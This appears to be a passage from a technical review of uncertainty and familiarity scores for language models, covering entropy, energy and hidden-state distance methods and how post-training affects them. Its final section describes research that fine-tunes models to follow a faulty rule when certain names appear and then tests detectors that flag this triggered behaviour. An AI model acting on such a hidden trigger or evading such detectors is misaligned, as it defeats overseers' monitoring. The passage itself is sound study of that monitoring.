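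Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, directly compare ranking before and after post-training, although they call it calibration. They sampled 12 answers to each question from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, and measured uncertainty as the variance of the answers' embeddings. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into a search engine, it was 0.778 for the base model and 0.681 for the chat model.

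No increasing transformation of this score could close the gap. But spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question raised the chat model's results to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model's hardly changed. The chat model's uncertainty thus depended more on the exact wording of the question than the base model's did. The two models also get different questions wrong, so some of the gap may come from differences in the errors each score had to detect.

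### The missing OOD comparison

None of these before-and-after comparisons measures the AUROC of an OOD score. Kadavath, Tian, Zhu, Nakkiran, Leng, Cox, and their respective colleagues compare confidence with correctness. Xiao and colleagues report "out-domain" results, but these are calibration errors on a different multiple-choice dataset, and they don't test whether a detector can tell the two datasets apart.

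Their results can't simply replace the missing measurement, because a reward can reverse how a score ranks familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Suppose a bank's assistant starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two answers to a familiar card question, and 0.5 each for two answers to a question in Faroese. MSP correctly ranks the Faroese question as less familiar. If the two card answers then earn equal rewards, but one Faroese answer, a polite stock reply, earns 1 more than the other, a β of 0.5 leaves the MSP at 0.8 for the card question and raises it to 0.881 for the Faroese one. MSP now wrongly ranks the Faroese question as more familiar. A different reward could correct an initially wrong ranking.

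A fair comparison would also have to control for the prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A base model has no such roles. If an experimenter gives the base model plain text and the assistant a chat template, a difference in AUROC could come from the template as well as the training.

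## Token entropy and agreement between sampled answers

MSP and perplexity measure how much probability a model gives to the tokens it chose. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible tokens at each step, and semantic entropy measures how much several complete answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers mostly use these two entropy scores to predict wrong answers, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar. Preference tuning also tends to make an assistant's answers more uniform, which affects both scores.

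### Two entropies for one set of answers

At position t of an answer, the model gives each token v in the vocabulary a probability p_t(v). Token entropy is the entropy of this distribution, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

```
H = (1/T) · Σ_t H_t,    where  H_t = - Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v)
```

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because different sentences can mean the same thing. A model that hesitates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has a high token entropy but no doubt about the fact. Their method has three steps:

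1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c and compute the entropy over the clusters:

```
SE = - Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)
```

Kuhn and colleagues checked the second step by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. The clustering model was right for 92.7% of those from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from another question-answering dataset. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a simpler version that replaces p(c) with the share of samples in each cluster.

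An example from Kuhn and colleagues can illustrate both scores. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Suppose ten samples match these proportions and each word is one token.

| Answer | Samples | Token entropy (nats) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5 | 0.94 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 4 | 0.47 | Paris |
| "London" | 1 | 0.94 | London |

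The first token has an entropy of 0.94 in every sample. After "It's", the word "Paris" is certain and has an entropy of 0, so that answer averages 0.47. The mean token entropy over all ten samples is 0.75. Semantic entropy is only 0.33 because it merges the first two rows into one cluster with probability 0.9. Token entropy is the same for "Paris" and "London" because the model drew both from the same distribution, so it can't be used to identify which of these two answers is wrong.

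Clusters need to be weighted by their probability. Kuhn and colleagues also give an estimate that averages −log p(c) over the clusters. If each cluster counted once in that average, the result here would be 1.20 nats instead of 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues tested their method, semantic entropy, on base models from the OPT family, including one with 30 billion parameters. It predicted accuracy better than comparable scores, and its advantage grew with model size. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cites later work by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) as showing that a threshold on semantic entropy is a highly competitive detector of hallucinations. The main drawback is the computation that sampling requires, which the 2025 paper reduces by 41% with a Bayesian estimate.

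### Varied answers and unfamiliar questions

Neither entropy is an out-of-distribution score by itself. "Suggest a name for my cat" is a familiar request, but ten samples may give ten different names. The semantic entropy is then log 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. A question in Faroese about a card's credit limit may be unfamiliar, but the assistant might reply all ten times that it can't help. The semantic entropy is then zero, so a detector that treats high entropy as a sign of unfamiliar input would flag the cat request and accept the Faroese question. A detector that used token entropy would probably make the same mistake, since a name has many plausible first tokens and a stock reply has few.

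The literature on uncertainty distinguishes two causes of doubt. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the data, for example when a prompt has several valid answers, and epistemic when the model lacks knowledge. Their example of the latter is a model trained mostly on English that receives a language with little training data. In theory, one can separate the two by averaging over many models that fit the training data:

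```
entropy of the averaged prediction
    = average entropy of each model's prediction  +  mutual information
```

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. Suppose two such models answer the Faroese question, one always with 2,000 euros and the other always with 5,000. Each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged prediction is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.69, all of it mutual information. If both models instead spread their probability evenly over the same ten cat names, the entropy is 2.30 and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore ranks the two requests correctly, unlike the entropy of a single model.

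*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues did not use mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models.

The separation is less strict in practice. A single well-calibrated model spreads its probability over several answers when it lacks the information to identify the right one, so disagreement between samples can reveal missing knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues found this calibration in base models that answer briefly, but not reliably in instruction-tuned models.

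### Ten samples with the same answer

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often an assistant's sampled answers agree so completely that semantic entropy carries no information. Liu had the instruct version of Qwen3-14B answer each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions ten times, with at most 40 tokens per answer. On 40.0% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster.

Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so it can't rank them, and its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.500 by definition. The more informative result is how often this happens. Token entropy, which Liu computed from a single answer, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. On the remaining questions the two scores were almost equal, at 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy. Token entropy was slightly better and required no extra samples, but neither score detected wrong answers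 well.

Liu then compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions.

| Model | Stage | Questions with one cluster | Mean number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | instruction-tuned | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr-7B | instruction-tuned, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
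| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3-8B | instruction-tuned | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3-8B | instruction-tuned, then DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Post-training probably caused the large difference between the two Qwen models, since they used the same architecture and compression. The effect varies greatly between developers. Tulu-3 was also preference-tuned, but it gave uniform answers to only one question in 200.

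Liu concludes that DPO, not instruction tuning, causes the collapse, but the evidence for this is weaker. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, and the mean number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each of the two stages. In the Tulu-3 series, the mean fell during instruction tuning and partly recovered afterwards. Qwen3 has no public checkpoint between its base and instruct versions, so Liu could not break down the largest effect by stage.

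Token entropy also fell on the same 200 questions, from an average of 1.175 nats for the Mistral base model to 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO. The final value was 66% of the base model's, whereas mean semantic entropy fell only from 2.170 to 1.897, or 87% of the base model's. At least for Zephyr, these measurements suggest the opposite of Liu's claim, based on the 66% figure, that preference tuning suppresses the variety of answers far more than the uncertainty about individual tokens. Liu computed token entropy from only the ten most probable tokens, which may distort the comparison, because a base model is likely to have more probability outside the top ten.

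Other studies also report this loss of variety. Liu cites Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) as showing that RLHF makes outputs less diverse, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. Liu also cites *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), in which a measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO, and changing the prompt recovered two thirds of the base model's diversity. Those studies treat uniformity mainly as a problem for output quality, for example because it makes writing less creative. Liu adds the connection to scores that rely on disagreement between samples.

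Researchers are still investigating where in post-training the loss occurs. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites another 2026 paper with this question as its title. According to Liu, *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised token entropy but lowered the entropy of the final answers.

### Deciding which answers are the same

Liu's figures depend heavily on the clustering method, and the main method ignores meaning. It splits each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs (a Jaccard similarity of 0.4). It would merge the contradictory answers "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Rome" because they share 14 of 22 distinct pairs, or 64%. This error is more likely with assistants than with base models because assistants often restate the question in a fixed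 form. Some questions counted as having "one answer" may therefore have had several.

On 200 questions with Qwen3-14B, different clustering methods gave very different results:

| Clustering method | Questions with one cluster |
|---|---|
| Mutual implication, as in Kuhn and colleagues, with three sizes of judging model | 6.0–9.0% |
| Shared character pairs | 28.5% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 71.5% |

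Liu calls the character-pair method the most conservative, but mutual implication found far fewer uniform questions. Liu attributes this to the implication models separating paraphrases, such as answers that agree but add different details, which is plausible for answers of a sentence or more. Semantic entropy based on mutual implication still had AUROCs of only 0.501 to 0.512 on these questions. The entropy was zero on fewer than a tenth of them, so the loss of variety can't fully explain why it failed. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may repeat it in many different words.

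The comparisons between base and instruct models use only character pairs, so we don't know how large the gap would be with a method that compares meaning. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen3-14B's answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the share of 50 questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 32% to 8%. Higher temperatures also made single clusters less common, although 38% of questions still had one cluster at a temperature of 1.5.

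Two of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. Mistral-7B-Instruct's sampled answers form a single cluster on 1.0% of 200 questions with a similarity threshold of 0.4, but on 63.3% of 30 questions in a separate test of compression with a threshold of 0.6. A higher threshold can only split clusters, so the second figure should be lower unless those 30 questions were very unusual. Perhaps Liu compared pairs of characters in one test and pairs of words in the other.

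The direction of the Qwen result probably holds despite these problems, because a drop from 9.26 clusters to 3.58 is large. The 40% should not serve as an estimate for other assistants, because Liu tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, almost all compressed to 4 bits. Liu recommends that operators measure the share of uniform questions on their own model.

### How well token entropy detects errors

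Token entropy's usefulness depends on the task. Across all of TruthfulQA, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.520 in Liu's first analysis and 0.599 when a small Llama model judged correctness. Its AUROC was above chance in half of the 24 categories and below chance in the other half, where the model was more certain when it was wrong.

Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and 93.2% of the half where its answers had the lowest entropy. The highest token entropy in an answer separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.724, and the mean token entropy did so with 0.706. But wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone reached 0.849. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002.

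All these figures concern wrong answers, but Liu also compared token entropy with two rough measures of familiarity and found almost no correlation. The first measure, the similarity between a question's embedding and those of its ten nearest neighbours in TruthfulQA, had a correlation of 0.119 with token entropy. This is weak evidence about the training data, because the neighbours came from the test set. The second measure, how recent the facts in a question are, had a correlation of only −0.067 with token entropy, even though accuracy fell from 22.9% on questions about facts from before the models' training cutoff to 2.0% on questions about facts from after 2025. An operator who relied on token entropy to notice questions about recent events would miss most of them.

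### Semantic Energy

Sampled answers can agree even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, so some researchers have gone back to using the raw logits. *D²HScore* (2025), for example, includes the averaged energy score from the summarisation experiments. Two newer scores use the logits differently.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, keep the clusters of semantic entropy but replace probabilities with logits. They take the logit z of each token that the model actually wrote, reverse its sign, and average over the answer's T_i tokens. They then add up these averages for all answers i in a cluster and divide by the total number of samples n:

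```
U = (1/n) · Σ_{i in cluster} (1/T_i) · Σ_t ( -z(x_t) )
```

A lower energy means the answer is more reliable. If all five samples agree and their tokens have an average logit of 15, the energy is −15. If the average logit is 20 but only three of the five agree, it is −12. Because the score combines agreement with the size of the logits, it can still distinguish between questions on which all samples agree.

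Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, an assistant with an optional thinking mode, and on Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.500.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, one cluster | Answers that were right, one cluster |
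|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 75.1% |
| ERNIE | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 77.0% |
| ERNIE | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 85.9% |

Complete agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, since Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions to which it always gave the same answer. Semantic entropy still performs well above chance over all questions here but did poorly on TruthfulQA, so Liu's benchmark may be unusually hard for it.

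Semantic Energy improves on semantic entropy in all four comparisons, but almost any informative score would do so where there is only one cluster. Ma and colleagues use semantic entropy as their only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether logits work better than log-probabilities. A chosen token's logit equals its log-probability plus the log-sum-exp of all logits at that position, so the improvement could come entirely from the log-probability.

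Token entropy and average log-probability can rank questions differently when there is only one cluster, although Liu claims that these two scores and Semantic Energy must rank them identically. For example, the next-token distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives its top token a lower probability than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) does, so it is more uncertain by log-probability, but it is less uncertain by entropy (0.69 nats against 0.95). Liu also puts Semantic Energy's AUROC on single-cluster questions at about 0.565, but the four values in the table average 0.634.

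### Spilled Energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare logits at two successive steps. They extend the idea of *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* from classifiers to sequences. On this reading, the logit of the token x_i describes how plausible the text is up to and including x_i. The log-sum-exp at the next step adds up all possible continuations of that text, so it should describe the same thing. The spilled energy is the difference between them:

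```
ΔE_i = log Σ_k exp( z_{i+1}(k) )  -  z_i(x_i)
```

If "Rome" has a logit of 20 and the log-sum-exp at the next step is 18, the spilled energy is −2. Minut and colleagues find that higher values are associated with wrong answers. They write the difference with both signs in their definition, so anyone reproducing the score should first check which sign to use.

The score uses only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a full sentence. Minut and colleagues find these tokens by prompting the model for a brief answer, and take the lowest value if there are several. This restriction improves the average AUROC by about 24%. Without it, punctuation and the first words of sentences cause false alarms, because many tokens could follow them.

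The table gives average AUROCs over nine benchmarks for detecting wrong answers. Marginal energy is the classifier energy score at one step, and the table again uses the lowest value.

| Score | Llama-3 8B, base | Llama-3 8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the answer token | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Marginal energy | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.711 |
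| Spilled energy | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |

Spilled energy is one of the few scores that have been compared directly on models with and without instruction tuning, and it works better on the instruct versions of both Llama-3 and Mistral. Confidence based on logits got slightly worse with instruction tuning on Llama-3 but considerably better on Mistral, although Minut and colleagues say in their conference slides that it degrades.

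The averages combine very different scores from individual tasks. On the Llama-3 instruct model, spilled energy scored 0.930 on HotpotQA questions that came with supporting text, but 0.477 on IMDB film reviews. Marginal energy varied even more, scoring 0.976 and 0.144 on the same two tasks. Reversing the sign would turn the 0.144 into a useful 0.856, but an operator would have to know for each task whether high or low energy signals an error.

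### Effects of shifting the logits

Training with cross-entropy does not determine the overall level of the logits, as the three-class example with a shift of 4 showed. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the two entropies, because they use only probabilities. The energy-based scores respond in different ways.

| Score | Same shift at every position of every answer | Shifts that differ between positions |
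|---|---|---|
| Token entropy and semantic entropy | no effect | no effect |
| Classifier energy, averaged over tokens | changes values but not the ranking | can change the ranking |
| Semantic Energy | can change the ranking | can change the ranking |
| Spilled energy | no effect | can change the ranking |

Semantic Energy is the most sensitive to a constant shift in the logits, because it multiplies the average logit by the share of samples that agree. In the example above, the five agreeing samples had an energy of −15 and looked more reliable than the three at −12. Subtracting 18 from every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but the average logits become −3 and 2 and the energies become 3 and −1.2, so the answer with less agreement now looks more reliable.

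Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, and attribute their usefulness to implicit constraints from the network's initialisation and regularisation. They describe cross-entropy as insensitive to the scale of the logits, but doubling every logit changes the probabilities. Cross-entropy is insensitive to a shift, where the same constant is added to every logit.

Shifting all logits by the same amount at every step leaves spilled energy unchanged, because the shift cancels in the subtraction, but shifting them at only one of the two steps changes it. If every logit at the step after "Rome" drops by 4, the spilled energy falls from −2 to −6, although the model's output probabilities stay the same. The two quantities therefore need not be equal in a correct language model. They would have to be equal only if training put the logits of successive steps on a common scale,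 which cross-entropy does not do.

Subtracting the log-sum-exp from the logits at each position turns them into log-probabilities. The spilled energy then equals the negative log-probability of the answer token. Any information it adds beyond that log-probability must therefore come from the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't constrain. This level may still be useful, just as energy often works for classifiers, and the results on instruct models suggest that it is. But the main comparison uses the raw logit as its baseline instead of the log-probability, so it doesn't show how much the level contributes. The level may also behave differently after another round of post-training.

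An operator with access to the logits can measure this contribution by computing each score from both the raw logits and the log-probabilities. If an interface returns only log-probabilities, the operator can compute only the second version.

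## Hidden-state distances as predictors of wrong answers

Distances between hidden states separated text from other domains almost perfectly in frozen LLaMA models, and they take far less computation than sampling ten answers to every question. An operator could also use them to withhold wrong answers, but only to the extent that the requests the model gets wrong are also the unfamiliar ones.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

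Hidden-state distance can fail to predict wrong answers in two ways. A bank's assistant may answer a familiar question incorrectly, such as one about the deadline for disputing a payment, or answer an unfamiliar one correctly, such as a question in Faroese about a credit limit.

As an invented example, suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests in a month.

| Invented example | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
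|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar requests | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Unfamiliar requests get wrong answers 30% of the time, against 10% for familiar ones. Using a perfect detector of unfamiliar requests to withhold answers would catch only 30 of the 120 wrong answers and would also withhold 70 right ones, raising the share of right answers among those given from 88% to 90%. The detector's AUROC is 1.0 for unfamiliar requests but 0.585 for wrong answers, counting ties as half.

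The result also depends on the mix of requests. If half of the 1,000 requests were unfamiliar and the error rates stayed the same, the AUROC for wrong answers would rise to 0.656 even with the same detector and assistant. Mixing four collections of summaries raised the correlation between input distance and quality in the same way.

### Distances for each generated token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, adapted the Mahalanobis distance to predict wrong answers. Their method measures the distance from good answers instead of the distance from the training data:

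1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and grade each answer.
2. Keep the tokens of the good answers. On five datasets an answer counts as good if it matches the reference exactly. On the others it needs a score above 0.3 on AlignScore, a learned measure of how well one text supports another.
3. At each layer l, compute the mean μ_l and covariance Σ_l of these tokens' hidden states.
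4. For a new answer with T tokens, compute the distance of every token's hidden state h_{l,t} at each layer, and average over the tokens:

```
D_l = (1/T) · Σ_t  (h_{l,t} - μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (h_{l,t} - μ_l)
```

A relative version subtracts the distance to tokens that the model generates for a set of background prompts.

Good answers replace the training data as the reference for the distance, because a general model's training data are rarely available and may cover tasks that the model performs poorly on. Even the plain distance therefore needs graded answers, unlike the distances used to detect unfamiliar text.

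Earlier methods averaged the hidden states before computing a single distance, which can hide unusual tokens. Suppose the reference states are one-dimensional with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer has two tokens with states 3 and −3. The averaged state is 0, so its distance is 0. Each token has a squared distance of 9, so the average of the squared token distances is 9.

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. Both are probably base models, since the paper describes only a third model, Mistral 7B, as instruction-tuned. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which suits selective generation because it tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the system withholds more of the most suspicious ones. A PRR of 1 means the score does as well as a perfect ordering by quality, 0 means it does no better than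 withholding answers at random, and a negative value means it does worse than random.

When hidden states were averaged over the whole answer, the plain, relative and robust distances mostly had PRRs close to zero or below. They predicted wrong answers only on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where the probability of the answer still did better. Token-level distances did better than these averaged versions on every dataset except the SAMSum chats, where all versions performed about equally. Middle layers usually worked best. Selecting good answers also raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

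### Training a predictor on the distances

The best layer varies between tasks, so Vazhentsev and colleagues train a linear regression that combines the distances from all layers. They fit the Gaussians on one part of the training data and compute distances for the answers in the other part, because a Gaussian lies closer to the answers it was fitted to than to new ones. Distances at different layers are strongly correlated, so they compress the distances into ten components before training the regression to predict answer quality. They then refit the Gaussians on all the training data.

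They combine this trained score with the probability of the whole answer in two ways. One adds the probability to the regression as another input. The other, a hybrid rule, ranks answers by probability alone if their trained distance score is low, and otherwise by a weighted average of the two ranks. The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B, using the relative distance. Quality means accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets.

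| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances only | Regression with probability | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

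Trained distances clearly predict quality on most of these tasks, and they often add information that the answer probability lacks. On TriviaQA they do much worse than the probability. Trivia questions resemble one another in form, so distance from good trivia answers may be a weak indicator of whether the model has learned a particular fact. The advantage of trained distances on MMLU depends on the model. With Gemma, they scored 0.537 and the answer probability scored 0.784.

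The GSM8K result needs checking against length, which alone predicted wrong answers to these problems well in Liu's test of Qwen3-14B. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not include length among their baselines, so some of the 0.606 may come from differences in length that affect the average distance.

On most datasets, using 200 to 500 graded answers gave results only slightly worse than using 2,000 to 5,000. The two combined scores increased the computation needed for an answer by 5% to 8%, while scores based on repeated sampling increased it by at least 315%.

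A small test used Mistral 7B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to find false claims within longer answers. The trained distances were weak predictors on their own, with an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 of the claim's probability. Claim-conditioned probability, which is computed using only alternative tokens that would support or contradict the claim, reached 0.716. Adding the distances to it through the hybrid rule was useful, raising the AUROC to 0.750.

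### What happens on a new task

To test transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 examples from each dataset except one and tested on the one left out. The table compares these results with those from training on the test task itself, again for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Left-out dataset | Answer probability | Regression, same task → new task | Hybrid rule, same task → new task |
|---|---|---|---|
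| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.408 → 0.314 | 0.297 → 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.506 → 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.308 → 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.653 → 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 → 0.681 | 0.609 → 0.770 |

The regression falls below the answer probability, which needs no training, on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The hybrid rule is more robust, but on the first three datasets its PRR differs from that of the answer probability by at most 0.011. Much of its robustness may come from relying on the probability when the distances stop helping. MMLU is the exception, because the hybrid rule did better there after training on other tasks than after training on MMLU. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this as evidence of broad generalisation, but it could also mean that the rule's settings are unstable. The test includes no version that uses distances alone.

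Predictors trained directly on hidden states have a similar problem. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether an answer was right. Its input was the hidden state of the answer's last token at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B or Mistral-7B. The table gives AUROCs for MMLU and two other multiple-choice datasets. RACE tests reading comprehension, and SWAG involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

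| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.762 |
| SWAG | SWAG | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| MMLU | RACE | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.735 |
| MMLU | SWAG | 0.547 | 0.664 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.640 |
| MMLU and RACE | SWAG | 0.548 | 0.682 |

The predictors transfer fairly well between MMLU and RACE but poorly between either of them and SWAG. All three datasets use lettered options, so a shared answer format is not enough for good transfer. Adding a second training dataset hardly helps. The predictors apparently learn some features of right answers that are specific to one kind of question and some that apply more widely.

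Ha and Vo then added what they call data-agnostic features, which have the same meaning on every task. For multiple-choice questions, these are the four option probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short written answers, they are the average and maximum of token entropy and of negative log-probability. The additions improved transfer in most cases but made it worse in some. Keeping only the 300 hidden-state features most correlated with correctness did not reliably help either.

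In some of the failures, the random forest gave the added features too little weight, which is plausible when there are only five of them alongside 4,096 numbers from the hidden state. But Vazhentsev and colleagues' regression combines the probability with only ten distance components, and it still transferred badly to TruthfulQA. Too little weight on the probability therefore can't be the only problem. The relation between hidden states and errors probably also differs between tasks.

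### Plain distances on chat models

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on three instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They chose these old models because human annotations of their answers already existed. They describe distances fitted to training data as "familiarity or out-of-distribution signals" rather than as measures of confidence in an answer.

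It uses four tasks, each with 1,000 training examples and about 2,000 test examples. In RAGTruth, the model answers from a supplied text, and human annotators marked statements that the text contradicts or doesn't support. PreciseWikiQA contains short questions about Wikipedia articles, and LongWiki contains questions that require long answers. The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about invented things, so the right response is to say that they are unknown. A Llama 3.1 model judged the answers on the last three tasks.

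The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad answers, averaged over the three models. The hybrid score is the average of an answer's perplexity percentile and its Mahalanobis distance percentile, both computed relative to the training examples.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Answer probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
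| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid (perplexity and Mahalanobis) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The plain and relative distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not have unusual hidden states, because the same model generates both good and bad answers. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5, as on PreciseWikiQA, but not one of 0.27, which means bad answers were usually closer to the reference than good ones.

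The choice of reference data may explain this. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to each task's whole training set, not just to the good answers, and bad answers outnumbered good ones in all 12 test sets. On NonExistentRefusal, the models accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of cases. If the training answers were similar to the test answers, a typical one would describe something that doesn't exist, and an honest "I don't know of this" would be far from the mean.

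Answer length may also contribute, particularly on RAGTruth, where bad answers were a smaller majority. For Llama 2 13B, the share of bad answers rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. The distance is computed from the average of an answer's token states, and an average over many tokens varies less than one over few. If tokens were independent, an average over 100 of them would have half the standard deviation of an average over 25. Long answers would then lie closer to the centre and look more familiar, even though they contain more errors. The study does not test this explanation for the distances.

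The hybrid score matches perplexity to two decimals on all four tasks, which is suspicious because distance makes up half of the score. The training set is probably too small. The hidden states of the 7B models have 4,096 dimensions, and 1,000 answers cannot determine a covariance matrix that large. In the directions that these answers do not cover, almost any new answer looks extreme. If every test answer has a larger distance than all the training answers, each gets a distance percentile of 1. The hybrid then adds the same constant to every answer and ranks them exactly as perplexity does. In that case, the experiment did not test whether distance adds anything to perplexity. Token-level distances reduce this problem because every answer contributes many vectors to the covariance estimate.

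These results show that a standard Mahalanobis distance can be badly misleading about errors on a chat model, and no other tested score was reliable everywhere. With the model fixed, the rankings of scores on different tasks had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.09 to 0.13, so the best score on one task is a poor guide to the best score on another. Agnimo and colleagues did not test the token-level method, so these results do not refute it.

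### Distances from trusted behaviour

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used distances to detect when a model departs from a trusted way of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" or one of 15 similar names. When it contains "Bob" or one of 15 others, the models should follow a faulty rule that gives the right answer only some of the time.

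The trusted set contains only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contains difficult questions with new names from both groups. The detector must therefore accept hard questions and unfamiliar names while flagging use of the faulty rule.

Two distance scores were tested on the model's internal activations. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted points. The other is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted points around a new point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A point in a sparse region next to a dense cluster gets a high score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice between them made little difference.

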